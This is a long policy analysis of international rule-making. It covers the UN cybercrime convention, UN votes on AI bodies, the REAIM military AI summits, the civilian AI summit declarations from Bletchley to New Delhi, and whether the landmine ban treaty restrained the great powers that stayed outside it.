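| Who can join | Council of Europe members and states that helped to draft it; others by unanimous invitation | Any state, and regional organisations such as the EU |
| Crimes covered | Nine, including hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse material and copyright offences | Eleven: the same without copyright, plus grooming, sharing intimate images without consent, and money laundering |
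| Evidence sharing | Electronic evidence of any crime | Electronic evidence of the treaty's own crimes and of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Data held abroad | Police may obtain it with the lawful consent of a person entitled to disclose it | No equivalent rule |
| Safeguards | Human rights and proportionality; a party may refuse requests about political offences | Similar limits on police powers; a clause against using the treaty to suppress rights; a party may refuse requests that target political opinions |
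| Great powers | United States a party; Russia and China outside | Russia and China signed; the United States did not sign in Hanoi |

Unlike the Budapest Convention, the new treaty has a four-year threshold for sharing evidence, which makes it narrower on paper in that respect. Its critics seldom mention this and worry mainly about who will use the treaty. Suppose a government punishes "false news" with five years in prison and asks another party for a journalist's emails. The offence is serious enough to qualify, but the second government may refuse if its own law has no such crime, or if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request targets the journalist's opinions. A country with independent courts would probably refuse, but one with a similar law on false news could hand over the emails and cite a UN treaty as its authority.

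At the last drafting session, in August 2024, Iran asked delegates to delete the clause against using the convention to suppress rights. They refused by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote that December, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. The signatories included Britain and the EU, which had opposed starting the talks.

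The convention stays open for signature until 31 December 2026. It enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and in early December there was no public sign that this had happened. The negotiating committee also has a mandate to begin work, two years after the Assembly adopted the main text, on a protocol covering further crimes. Russia could use those talks to bring back the offences it failed to get into the convention. The convention must have at least 60 parties before they can consider the protocol for adoption.

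Russia obtained a universal treaty without the rule on data held abroad that it had objected to for two decades. But the governments that had at first voted against negotiating the treaty supplied much of its wording, and the Budapest Convention remains in force for its parties.

### A split vote on AI at the United Nations

The General Assembly's early resolutions on AI avoided such a split. The United States led the first, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024, as UN News reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). That July, the United States supported a resolution led by China on helping developing countries use AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to call the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize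 Global AI*.

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed the terms for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence each year but cannot make rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its co-chairs write the summary of the discussion, so governments do not negotiate it line by line. Both deal only with civilian AI.

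The United States let the founding resolution pass but opposed the appointment of the panel's members. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations. Particle News' *UN General Assembly appoints 40-member scientific panel on AI after recorded vote* reports that the American delegation had asked for the vote and argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote.

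American delegates had already warned of centralised control the previous autumn, when they voted against a resolution on military AI, the Arms Control Association reports. That fear is hard to reconcile with the powers of the panel, which went ahead despite the American objection but can only publish assessments. The United States may be thinking further ahead, as it was in Dubai, because a scientific finding that some models are dangerous could become the basis for a later demand to control them.

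The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union welcomed it as the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Four months later, Russia brought a resolution on both bodies to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions.

The committee approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian reports give 42. By the UN's count, 183 states took part, so supporters made up 58% of those voting for or against but 43% of all participants.

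The draft had 13 paragraphs and was co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The fullest account of its contents is *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The draft supported the panel and the dialogue and affirmed the UN's central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI. It also called for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries.

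Much of this was familiar UN language. Kommersant quotes a passage saying that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The passage follows the American-led resolution of March 2024 almost word for word. As with cybercrime, Russia built its text partly from its opponents' wording, which made it harder to oppose on its content.

Most of the recorded objections concerned the draft's effect on existing processes. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. The United States instead objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches,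 and RAPSI's account suggests that open-source software was one of them.

Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov acknowledged that other governments had accused Russia of setting up parallel negotiations and of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva dialogue. He said Russia had removed the most contentious passages and had not meant to split the consensus. In *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology.

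The procedural complaint has substance. Companies and researchers can speak in the Global Dialogue, and no majority can impose a conclusion there. Only governments vote in the Second Committee, and a simple majority is enough to pass a resolution. Russia asked the committee to take stock of the dialogue's first year, which moved part of the subject to a body where Russia could win. The EU objected to this move, so it could support both new UN bodies and still vote against a resolution praising them. The United States objected to the panel as well.

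*Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту*, a report by the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, notes that Russia's draft resolution gave the UN a leading role only in civilian AI. A year earlier, Russia had joined the United States in voting against the resolution on military AI. Russia wants the UN to have a central role in civilian AI, where American companies lead, but prefers to make its own decisions about its weapons.

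The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. By 5 December there was no public report of a plenary vote, so the resolution had passed only its committee stage. Whichever way the plenary goes, the result will be weak evidence of how much support the project will eventually have. The Assembly's work on a cybercrime treaty also began with 79 votes, in 2019, and five years later the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote.

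### China's plan and its proposed organisation

China voted for the Russian draft but has a larger programme of its own. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented an action plan in Shanghai, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan creates no legal duties. It covers data, computing power, standards, safety and help for developing countries, and gives the UN the main role in governance.

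Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, describes it as a platform for coordinating policy and building skills, particularly in developing countries. In December 2026, Mills still referred to it as a proposal. Mills reports that in October China published a "Xiong'an Vision", which supports rules centred on the UN and wider cooperation on open-source AI.

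China presents the organisation as a supplement to the UN, and may well mean it. The UN has little money for AI training and no models to share, whereas China has both. The closest precedent is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded after years of frustration over its small share of votes at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Britain, Germany and other American allies joined despite Washington's objections. The bank became a rival to the older lenders but often works with them, and it has financed many projects jointly with the World Bank.

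An organisation based in Shanghai would still give China advantages that it lacks at the UN in New York. The host usually has more say over staff, budgets and the agenda, and it can use training courses for foreign officials to spread its interpretation of "AI safety" without a vote. A ministry that learns to evaluate models with Chinese test questions may keep using them. The extent of China's influence will depend on the organisation's charter, especially on who funds it and whether members have equal votes.

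The United States has also built alternatives, though it seldom describes them as international governance. Its accord with six companies and its AI export packages let it promote its own terms without negotiating with all other states. Both great powers can decline one set of rules while offering another. China's version is easier for a poor country to join because members get a seat without having to buy anything.

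### Easier rules or more seats

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states gain from having many overlapping forums. These states can send experts to every forum, take each issue to the one that suits them best, and abandon any that becomes inconvenient. Weaker states have fewer diplomats and find it harder to hold a coalition together across several negotiations. Overlapping rules also let a government choose the least demanding text and claim to follow international standards.

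The other view is that most countries had never been part of a consensus that a vote in the General Assembly could divide. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the G7's and the Council of Europe's. It found that only seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none.

Support for the Russian draft went well beyond Russia's allies. Govorit Moskva lists Brazil, Egypt, India and Qatar among the states in favour. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in making the rules. These votes are better evidence that states wanted a say in the rules than that they agreed with Russia about what the rules should be.

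A rival forum can also spread the first forum's rules. In 2018 the UN General Assembly set up two groups on how states should behave in cyberspace. The United States sponsored one with 25 members, and Russia sponsored another open to every state. Both produced agreed reports in 2021, though many diplomats had expected the groups to contradict each other. The Russian-sponsored group reaffirmed the voluntary norms that a small expert group, including Americans, had written in 2015, which gave those norms many more supporters.

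In cybercrime, too, the later treaty kept most of the earlier one's content, because the states that opposed it kept taking part in the negotiations. The most important condition is therefore that the first forum's members take part in the second. If the United States avoids the UN's work on AI, its objections will have less effect on the wording, and China and Russia will meet less resistance when they define terms such as "digital sovereignty". The EU is better placed, since it voted against the Russian draft but still takes part in both bodies.

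For now, governments have few easy AI rules to choose between, because neither the Russian resolution nor the Chinese plan would bind anyone. The greater risk is that small states are invited to more forums than they can take part in. Zambia and China jointly lead a UN group of countries on building AI skills, so Zambia was a likely supporter of the Russian text. But it abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue.

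## How a great power's absence changes what other states sign

Zambia abstained over money, but governments deciding whether to support an AI text also look at who else has accepted it. If a great power has refused, they may fear accepting limits that a rival has refused, or may not want to displease an ally or patron. The states that draft the next text may also ask for less, hoping to bring the absent power back.

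Each motive should leave different evidence. If states fear a rival, those with dangerous neighbours should be the most reluctant to sign, and this effect should grow as the text becomes more specific. If states are deferring to a patron, its allies should be reluctant to sign whatever the text contains. If states are trying to bring the absent power back, the wording should reflect that, and the number of supporters could even rise.

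Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said at the A Coruña summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn. Suppose two rival armies are about to buy targeting systems that would take six months to test properly. If both test, neither falls behind and both make fewer mistakes. But either would gain a lead by skipping the tests while the other ran them, and each fears that the other will do so. Both may therefore skip the tests, even though they would prefer that both tested. If one refuses even to promise tests, the other has more reason to doubt that it will run them.

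The argument assumes that restraint reduces military strength, but not every measure in the REAIM texts does. An army that tests its software may find the faults before an enemy does. The REAIM Call to Action (2023) recognises that adopting AI too slowly could bring "a military disadvantage" and that adopting it too early could cause inadvertent harm.

### Three texts on military AI

The Hague summit's Call to Action had 57 state endorsers, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, though some news reports gave more than 60. In Seoul the next year, 61 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action and more than 90 sent representatives to the ministerial meeting, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). About two-thirds of the governments present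 therefore supported the text. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 governments present, about two-fifths, had endorsed that summit's text by the close. That rose to 40 by 26 February and 45 by July, the latest count available.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states | 57 | 61 | 35 at the close, 45 by July |
| Great powers among them | United States and China | United States | None |
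| Nuclear weapons | No passage | Human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | No passage |
| Human role | Humans remain responsible for decisions, with human oversight of AI systems | Appropriate involvement, including "human judgement and control over the use of force" | Involvement appropriate to the context; software that advises commanders should support human judgement, not replace it |
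| Arms races and weapons of mass destruction | No passage | Warns of an arms race and of AI helping to spread such weapons | No passage |
| Practical steps | National strategies and exchanges of good practice | Further discussion of testing, training and oversight | Testing rules in procurement, risk assessments, audit trails, incident reports and a responsible national official |

The nuclear passage entered the series only in Seoul. The Blueprint from REAIM (2024) calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The United States, Britain and France had used almost the same words about their own arsenals in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so at least three nuclear powers could accept the condition in 2024. In November 2024, two months after China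 refused the Blueprint, President Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China may therefore have objected to the forum or the exact wording more than to the principle.

By 2025 the nuclear powers were less willing to endorse such language in a wider forum. RSIS notes that none of them voted for a General Assembly resolution that year on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. An expert commission that the Dutch government had launched at the first summit went further than the Blueprint by recommending a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use. The A Coruña drafters left out that recommendation and took up only two of the commission's five main ones.

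The passage may have been left out to ask less of China, or because nuclear powers more widely were reluctant. It may also have lost its main sponsor. Its wording suggests that Western nuclear powers supplied it, and by 2026 the United States was no longer promoting such texts. An absent power can therefore weaken an agreement even when no one is trying to please it, because its diplomats no longer argue for the clauses they used to want.

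The drafters also removed the reference to control over the use of force, leaving "human judgement", the term American delegates prefer in Geneva. But they dropped the Seoul text's reference to the American-led Political Declaration too, so they were not simply following American preferences. The text became weaker on the most sensitive decisions but more demanding on routine military administration. The A Coruña endorsers invite armies to train operators in a structured phase before using a system, and to set up crisis communications in case AI causes an unintended escalation. They also warn that future systems, including "Artificial Superintelligence", may advance faster than methods for checking them.

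### Why fewer states signed in A Coruña

China's refusal to sign in 2024 had no visible effect on the number of signatories, which rose slightly. The number fell when the United States also stayed out. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington and Beijing find it hard to sign principles that either might oppose. Several delegates gave Reuters a similar explanation, emphasizing tensions between the United States and Europe.

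The list of endorsers only partly supports the explanation that states stayed away out of deference to Washington. By July, 24 of the other 31 NATO members were on the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, along with Australia, Japan and South Korea, which also depend on American protection. If deference had been the main motive, these governments should have been among the first to stay away. Some may have hesitated in February and signed later, once they saw that earlier signatories had faced no consequences.

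The seven NATO members that have not endorsed the declaration are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland and Slovakia. Four of them border Russia, and the same four have left the treaty banning landmines, so fear of a less restrained rival is a plausible motive. But Finland, which has also left that treaty and has a much longer border with Russia, endorsed the declaration. So did Ukraine, which is fighting Russia and has more reason than anyone to fear a handicap. Ukraine's government may have judged that testing and audit trails would barely hinder its army, or that European support was worth more than any lost flexibility. Some states may also be missing from the list only because their officials have not finished the paperwork.

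Other causes would have reduced support even if the United States had signed. The organisers had planned the summit for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum during the delay. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Their discomfort fits the fear of being bound, because a government can ignore a general principle more easily than a request for incident reports.

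Weariness with summits is harder to measure. The A Coruña summit was the third in three years to end with a declaration, and RSIS suggests that any fourth summit should focus on implementing the existing declarations. Some observers also blamed competition from the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. RSIS rejects this because the Netherlands and South Korea, which began the REAIM series, also sponsored those resolutions.

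The American refusal, the delay and the more specific text all came between the second summit and the third, so comparing the totals doesn't show how much each contributed. The ten late endorsements suggest that hesitation or slow procedure caused part of the original shortfall. Even with them, the third summit's total of 45 is well below the second's 61, and the two missing great powers can account for only part of the drop.

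### From Bletchley to Paris

The AI summits, which deal mainly with civilian systems, offer a second test because the United States stopped endorsing the agreed texts and later resumed. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU supported a ministerial statement on safety, without China. The hosts invited few governments to either meeting. Paris drew participants from more than 100 countries in February 2025, so its longer list of supporters doesn't show that its text was more persuasive.

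Nearly 60 governments supported the Paris statement, including China, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The United States and Britain refused. The American government gave no formal reasons, Law Gazette reported, but Vice President JD Vance warned in a speech at the summit against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, according to DW, a remark plainly aimed at China. But the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, so sharing a list of supporters with China cannot have been a decisive objection.

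Britain's stated reasons for not signing suggest that it wanted a more substantial statement, while the United States wanted less regulation. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the Paris text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to identify what the government disagreed with.

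Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement in 2025 looked like deference to the United States. The British government denied this, and the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position, as Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reported. Britain's later choices give mixed evidence. In February 2026 it endorsed the A Coruña text without the United States, which counts against simple deference. Two weeks later it endorsed the New Delhi text, which has less on global governance than the Paris statement it had found too thin. The reasons Britain gave in 2025 therefore do not explain its New Delhi endorsement. Deference might, but so might a new government policy or a wish for good relations with India.

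### What changed between Paris and New Delhi

India's summit in February 2026 ended with a much longer list of supporters. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations when the declaration was published. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Russia's presence on that list confirms the Chinese-language report that Russia endorsed the declaration.

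The table compares the New Delhi Declaration with the Paris text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety"; praise for Bletchley and Seoul | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI", but no use of the word "safety" |
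| Risks | A promise to keep addressing risks to reliable information | A wish to understand "potential security aspects" better |
| Governance | Support for cooperation on AI governance and for the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel | No use of the word "governance" and no reference to either UN body; "respecting national sovereignty" |
| Voluntariness | "Voluntary" once, for promises made at earlier summits | "Voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times |
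| Rights and equality | Human rights, gender equality and consumer protection | Wider access to AI and training, with no reference to human rights |
| Market power | Avoiding market concentration | Affordable access to AI resources, with nothing on concentration |

On safety, the New Delhi Declaration recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" alongside "appropriate policy frameworks", so a government could regulate strictly or hardly at all and still be consistent with it. Most of the other sections "take note" of a voluntary platform or set of principles without committing endorsers to use it.

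Company promises changed in a similar way. In Seoul, developers promised frameworks for managing severe risks. In New Delhi, they promised to share data on how people use AI and to make it work better in under-represented languages, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). These aims are useful, especially for countries whose languages AI models handle badly, but they address different problems from the severe risks covered in Seoul.

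### Why the United States came back

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government endorsed the declaration a day later. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he objected to bureaucracy and centralised control and argued that each country should govern AI according to its own needs. A declaration that respects sovereignty and has no governance clause is compatible with that position. Kratsios had also urged governments not to join "purely symbolic" efforts, though that phrase fairly describes much of the declaration.

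Brookings reads the signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. The United States also had a commercial reason to sign, because Kratsios was promoting the American AI exports programme. Oman Observer reported that the United States and India signed a separate declaration the same week, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". The summit declaration required almost nothing of the United States, and refusing to sign would have annoyed a host it was trying to win as a customer and partner.

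The EU presented its support for the same text very differently. The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) lists "strengthening global AI governance" among the stated purposes. It was published on the day Kratsios rejected that idea. Both sides could endorse the declaration because its drafters had left out the disputed word, and each could then describe the result to its own public as it liked.

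India had its own reasons for much of the change to a milder text, so the American refusal in Paris alone does not explain it. Two months before the summit, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said the organisers had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety" towards human development. In the same conversation, CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), he opposed rushing into tight regulation and praised voluntary compliance by companies. India saw AI as a chance for poorer countries to catch up, and it would probably have put access and skills first whoever governed in Washington.

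India's aims explain what the drafters added better than what they left out. India had endorsed the Paris statement, including its support for the UN dialogue and panel. Both bodies existed by the time of the New Delhi summit, and the dialogue was due to meet within five months. As a host speaking for developing countries, India had good reason to welcome them. But the United States had voted against appointing the panel's members that same month, and Kratsios criticised the dialogue by name. The wish for an American signature is therefore a likely reason the text did not welcome the two bodies, though other governments may also have wanted a short text that avoided disputes.

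The timing fits that reading but does not prove it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, matches the final declaration almost word for word. The drafters had settled the wording before the summit opened, so any concession came during earlier consultations. Krishnan had mentioned talks with American officials "at multiple levels", as well as with France, the EU and others. India then delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures but did not rewrite the text in that time.

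The New Delhi text won broader support than the Paris one but committed its endorsers to less. Whether that was a bad trade depends on what the Paris commitments were worth. Neither text was binding, but supporters of the Paris text had backed particular UN bodies that the United States opposed, and critics could later quote it against a government that tried to block those bodies. Endorsers of the New Delhi text made no such promise. Kratsios also doubted that the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" and "impact" was more than cosmetic, so even this much milder text did not satisfy Washington's wider demand for a change of approach.

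### China's changing participation

China endorsed the first text in both series and has since decided case by case whether to endorse later ones. In February 2026, it refused the A Coruña declaration and endorsed New Delhi's two weeks later. Its delegation was almost absent from New Delhi, according to Perrigo. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and India is a strategic rival of China.

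Chinese officials have consistently said they prefer to work through the UN. China recommended this at The Hague in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. In A Coruña, its delegation called for standards "based on broad consensus". But this preference does not predict what China signs. China refused the A Coruña text, which cites two General Assembly resolutions, and endorsed the New Delhi text, which leaves out the UN's AI bodies.

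Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, gave a fuller explanation in an article summarised by Geopolitechs. Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use", saw nothing in the declaration to offset the lead of countries that had developed military AI first, and needed room for its own forces to catch up. The article may reflect official thinking, but it is not a government statement. It is also odd to object to both vagueness and constraint, since vague principles are the easiest to comply with.

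The fear of being bound while a rival is free explains China's refusals to endorse military AI agreements fairly well. But the United States had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, so in that case China was the freer of the two. Jin argues that equal promises help whichever side is ahead. This problem is familiar in arms control, and new wording cannot fix it unless the leading state accepts more obligations than the others. On civilian AI, the declarations since Paris have stressed access for developing countries, which China also promotes, and have placed few demands on Chinese companies.

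### What middle powers can do alone

Horowitz and Kahn think the remaining states should carry on. Middle powers, meaning influential states below the great powers, have hosted every REAIM summit. They could take over some of the training and exchange of experience that the American-led Political Declaration had begun. Horowitz and Kahn would keep inviting the United States and China but stop worrying about how fully the two countries take part. They accept that this would make a broad consensus less likely.

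Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, was much more sceptical in New Delhi. He told Perrigo that companies in the United States, and to a small extent China, develop nearly all the most advanced systems, so other countries have little leverage over their development. This is a serious objection to a middle-power agreement on frontier models, but it has less force for military AI. France, South Korea, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have large or experienced armed forces, and all five have endorsed the A Coruña text. They can decide how their soldiers test and use a system, even if an American company built the model inside it. If several of them wrote the same tests into their purchasing contracts, suppliers would have a commercial reason to meet them.

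About two-thirds of the A Coruña group's members are European, and Brazil, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia are missing. The declaration, as published by REAIM, sets no deadlines and requires no reports, so outsiders cannot easily check whether endorsers have appointed the national official or kept the audit trails. The summit ended without a date or host for a fourth meeting.

Since February, middle powers have done more in other forums than in the REAIM series. The EU ratified the Council of Europe convention in May, seven countries led the push for negotiations on autonomous weapons in November, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

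DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argued that the UN dialogue should supply what New Delhi lacked, including measurable indicators and ways to hold governments to their promises. That would be hard, because the dialogue produces only a summary by its co-chairs. The Swiss organisers will face the same choice as India did. They could restore the Paris language on safety and governance and risk another American refusal, or keep the New Delhi wording and most of its 90 supporters. They could also publish a short text for everyone and a more demanding one that willing states could sign even if the United States refused.

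## Whether agreements change the great powers that stay out

A strict treaty that only willing states sign could still restrain the great powers that refuse it. Campaigners bet on this with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, China and Russia never joined.

In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower defended the idea that treaties can change the great powers that stay out. According to a review in E-International Relations, he argues that a treaty helps define acceptable conduct for all states, not just its members. Outsiders can reject the definition, but they still have to respond to it. For example, a government might promise to join later or argue that it needs an exception for one border. A government that does either concedes that using a banned weapon requires a justification, and critics can then hold it to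 what it said.

Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* (2020) traces this process through 25 years of American landmine policy. Campaigners and sympathetic politicians kept pointing to the gap between what officials said about landmines and what the armed forces did. Officials responded by accepting more of the humanitarian argument, but they never accepted the treaty. This gave them reason to look for alternatives and change doctrine, tactics and purchasing, until the United States had in effect abandoned a weapon it was still legally free to use.

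Sceptics reply that outsiders give up only what they hardly want. This extends the argument of George Downs and his co-authors that high compliance may show only that a treaty requires little. Landmines fit this view fairly well. Jennifer Erickson recounts in *Changing History?* that campaigners recruited retired military leaders to argue that the mines were unreliable and had little strategic value. Some mine manufacturers also supported the ban, because they expected to earn more from clearing mines than from selling them cheaply.

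### Evidence that would separate the two views

On both views, a great power would leave its mines in storage in most years, but the views differ on what it would do when mines become useful. If Bower is right, a government would hesitate, give its reasons, use mines sparingly and pay for substitutes. If the sceptics are right, it would use them as soon as the military benefit outweighed the drawbacks, and a new government that saw a larger benefit would readily drop the old limits.

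The treaty cannot have caused restraint that began before it, though the campaign behind the treaty might have. The two views overlap, because a treaty can add to the drawbacks of using a weapon. If an American general avoids mines for fear of offending allies, a sceptic can call that a practical drawback and Bower can call it social pressure. The practical question is whether the general would have acted differently without the treaty.

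### American landmine policy since 1992

The Stimson Center, an American think tank, counted seven American landmine policies since 1996, not including the latest change. The table also includes the export moratorium and the transfers to Ukraine. "Self-destructing" mines are designed to blow up or go dead after a set time. The treaty bans them too, because a person can still set them off before then.

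| Date | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Moratorium on exports |
| May 1996 | Clinton | No use of long-lived mines except in Korea and for training |
| 1998 | Clinton | Aim of joining the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives |
| February 2004 | George W. Bush | Aim of joining dropped; long-lived mines to go out of use everywhere after 2010 |
| June 2014 | Obama | No more production or purchases; aim of eventually joining |
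| September 2014 | Obama | No use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| January 2020 | Trump | Commanders may use self-destructing mines anywhere; production allowed |
| June 2022 | Biden | Korean limit restored; no transfers except for Korea's defence |
| November and December 2024 | Biden | Two transfers to Ukraine |
| 2 December 2025 | Trump | 2022 policy rescinded; commanders may again use self-destructing mines anywhere |

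The record up to 2024 supports Bower's argument. The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in 1991, last exported them in 1992 and last produced them in 1997, according to Amnesty International USA. The only known later use was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. American forces fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq during that period, so they had opportunities to use more.

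The United States also tightened its landmine policy despite military advice. In March 2014 General Martin Dempsey, the country's highest-ranking officer, called the mines "an important tool in the arsenal", according to a Heritage Foundation (2022) argument for keeping them. Less than four months later the Obama administration ended production and purchases. Just Security reported that the administration announced this on the last day of a treaty review conference in Mozambique and promised to pursue "diligently" solutions that would ultimately let the United States join. The choice of occasion suggests that the administration considered the treaty relevant.

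The order of events gives Bower's argument less support. The United States stopped exporting mines five years before the treaty existed and stopped using them on a large scale six years before. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992, so campaigners may have influenced some of this early restraint, but the treaty could not have. The United States also kept an exception for Korea, the one place where it had a firm plan to use mines. The Stimson Center points out that South Korea now controls the mines along the border with the North, so those mines no longer prevent the United States from joining.

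The war in Ukraine was a harder test because mines had become useful to a partner that was losing ground. On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual report of the campaign's research arm, notes that the transfers contradicted the administration's 2022 policy. The United States was outside the treaty, but it was supplying a member with weapons that Ukraine, as a party, had promised never to acquire.

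The administration still spoke of restraint, calling the transfers a "limited exception" (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Officials also stressed that the mines would go dead within weeks and that Ukraine had promised not to lay them in populated areas. Bower's theory predicts excuses of this kind, while the sceptics' theory predicts the transfers themselves. The mines will affect Ukrainian farmers however officials justified sending them.

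The policy Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out on 2 December 2025 went much further, removing the geographic limit and letting regional commanders decide when to use self-destructing mines. The memo also ended an American programme that helped other countries find and clear mines, according to Common Dreams. The United States had been the world's largest funder of such work. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, puts the American stockpile at about three million anti-personnel mines and says the new policy also allows the country to produce and transfer them.

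Permission to use mines does not mean that commanders will use them. The 2020 policy gave commanders similar freedom, but there was no known American use before President Biden withdrew the policy. This suggests that habit, training and allied opinion restrained the armed forces somewhat even when policy did not. But the phrase "effective abandonment" in Bower's 2020 article now looks too strong, because the United States had kept a large stockpile and most of the limits rested on decisions that a new administration could reverse with a memo. Social pressure seems to have narrowed American policy while mines had little value, but it did not prevent transfers once their value rose.

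### Russia, China and the wider record

Russia's record gives Bower's argument the least support, because there is little sign that the treaty has made Russia hesitate. Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since February 2022, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes Ukraine's foreign ministry as saying that extensive Russian use began in 2014. The Landmine Monitor's researchers think Russia is producing or developing new mines.

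China's record is milder and harder to interpret. It has voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty for about two decades, and ICBL-CMC has no evidence that it is currently producing mines. But it has never promised not to, so ICBL-CMC still lists it as a producer. China has given up very little by its restraint because it has not fought a major land war since 1979, and nobody knows whether that restraint would last through one.

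The production and sale of anti-personnel mines have fallen much further worldwide than one would expect given the countries that stayed out of the treaty. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and Amnesty counted 41 that had stopped by 2020. The 2025 list of producers had 12 countries, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing. The only transfers between states that the Monitor recorded that year were from the United States to Ukraine, although Iran was advertising mines for export.

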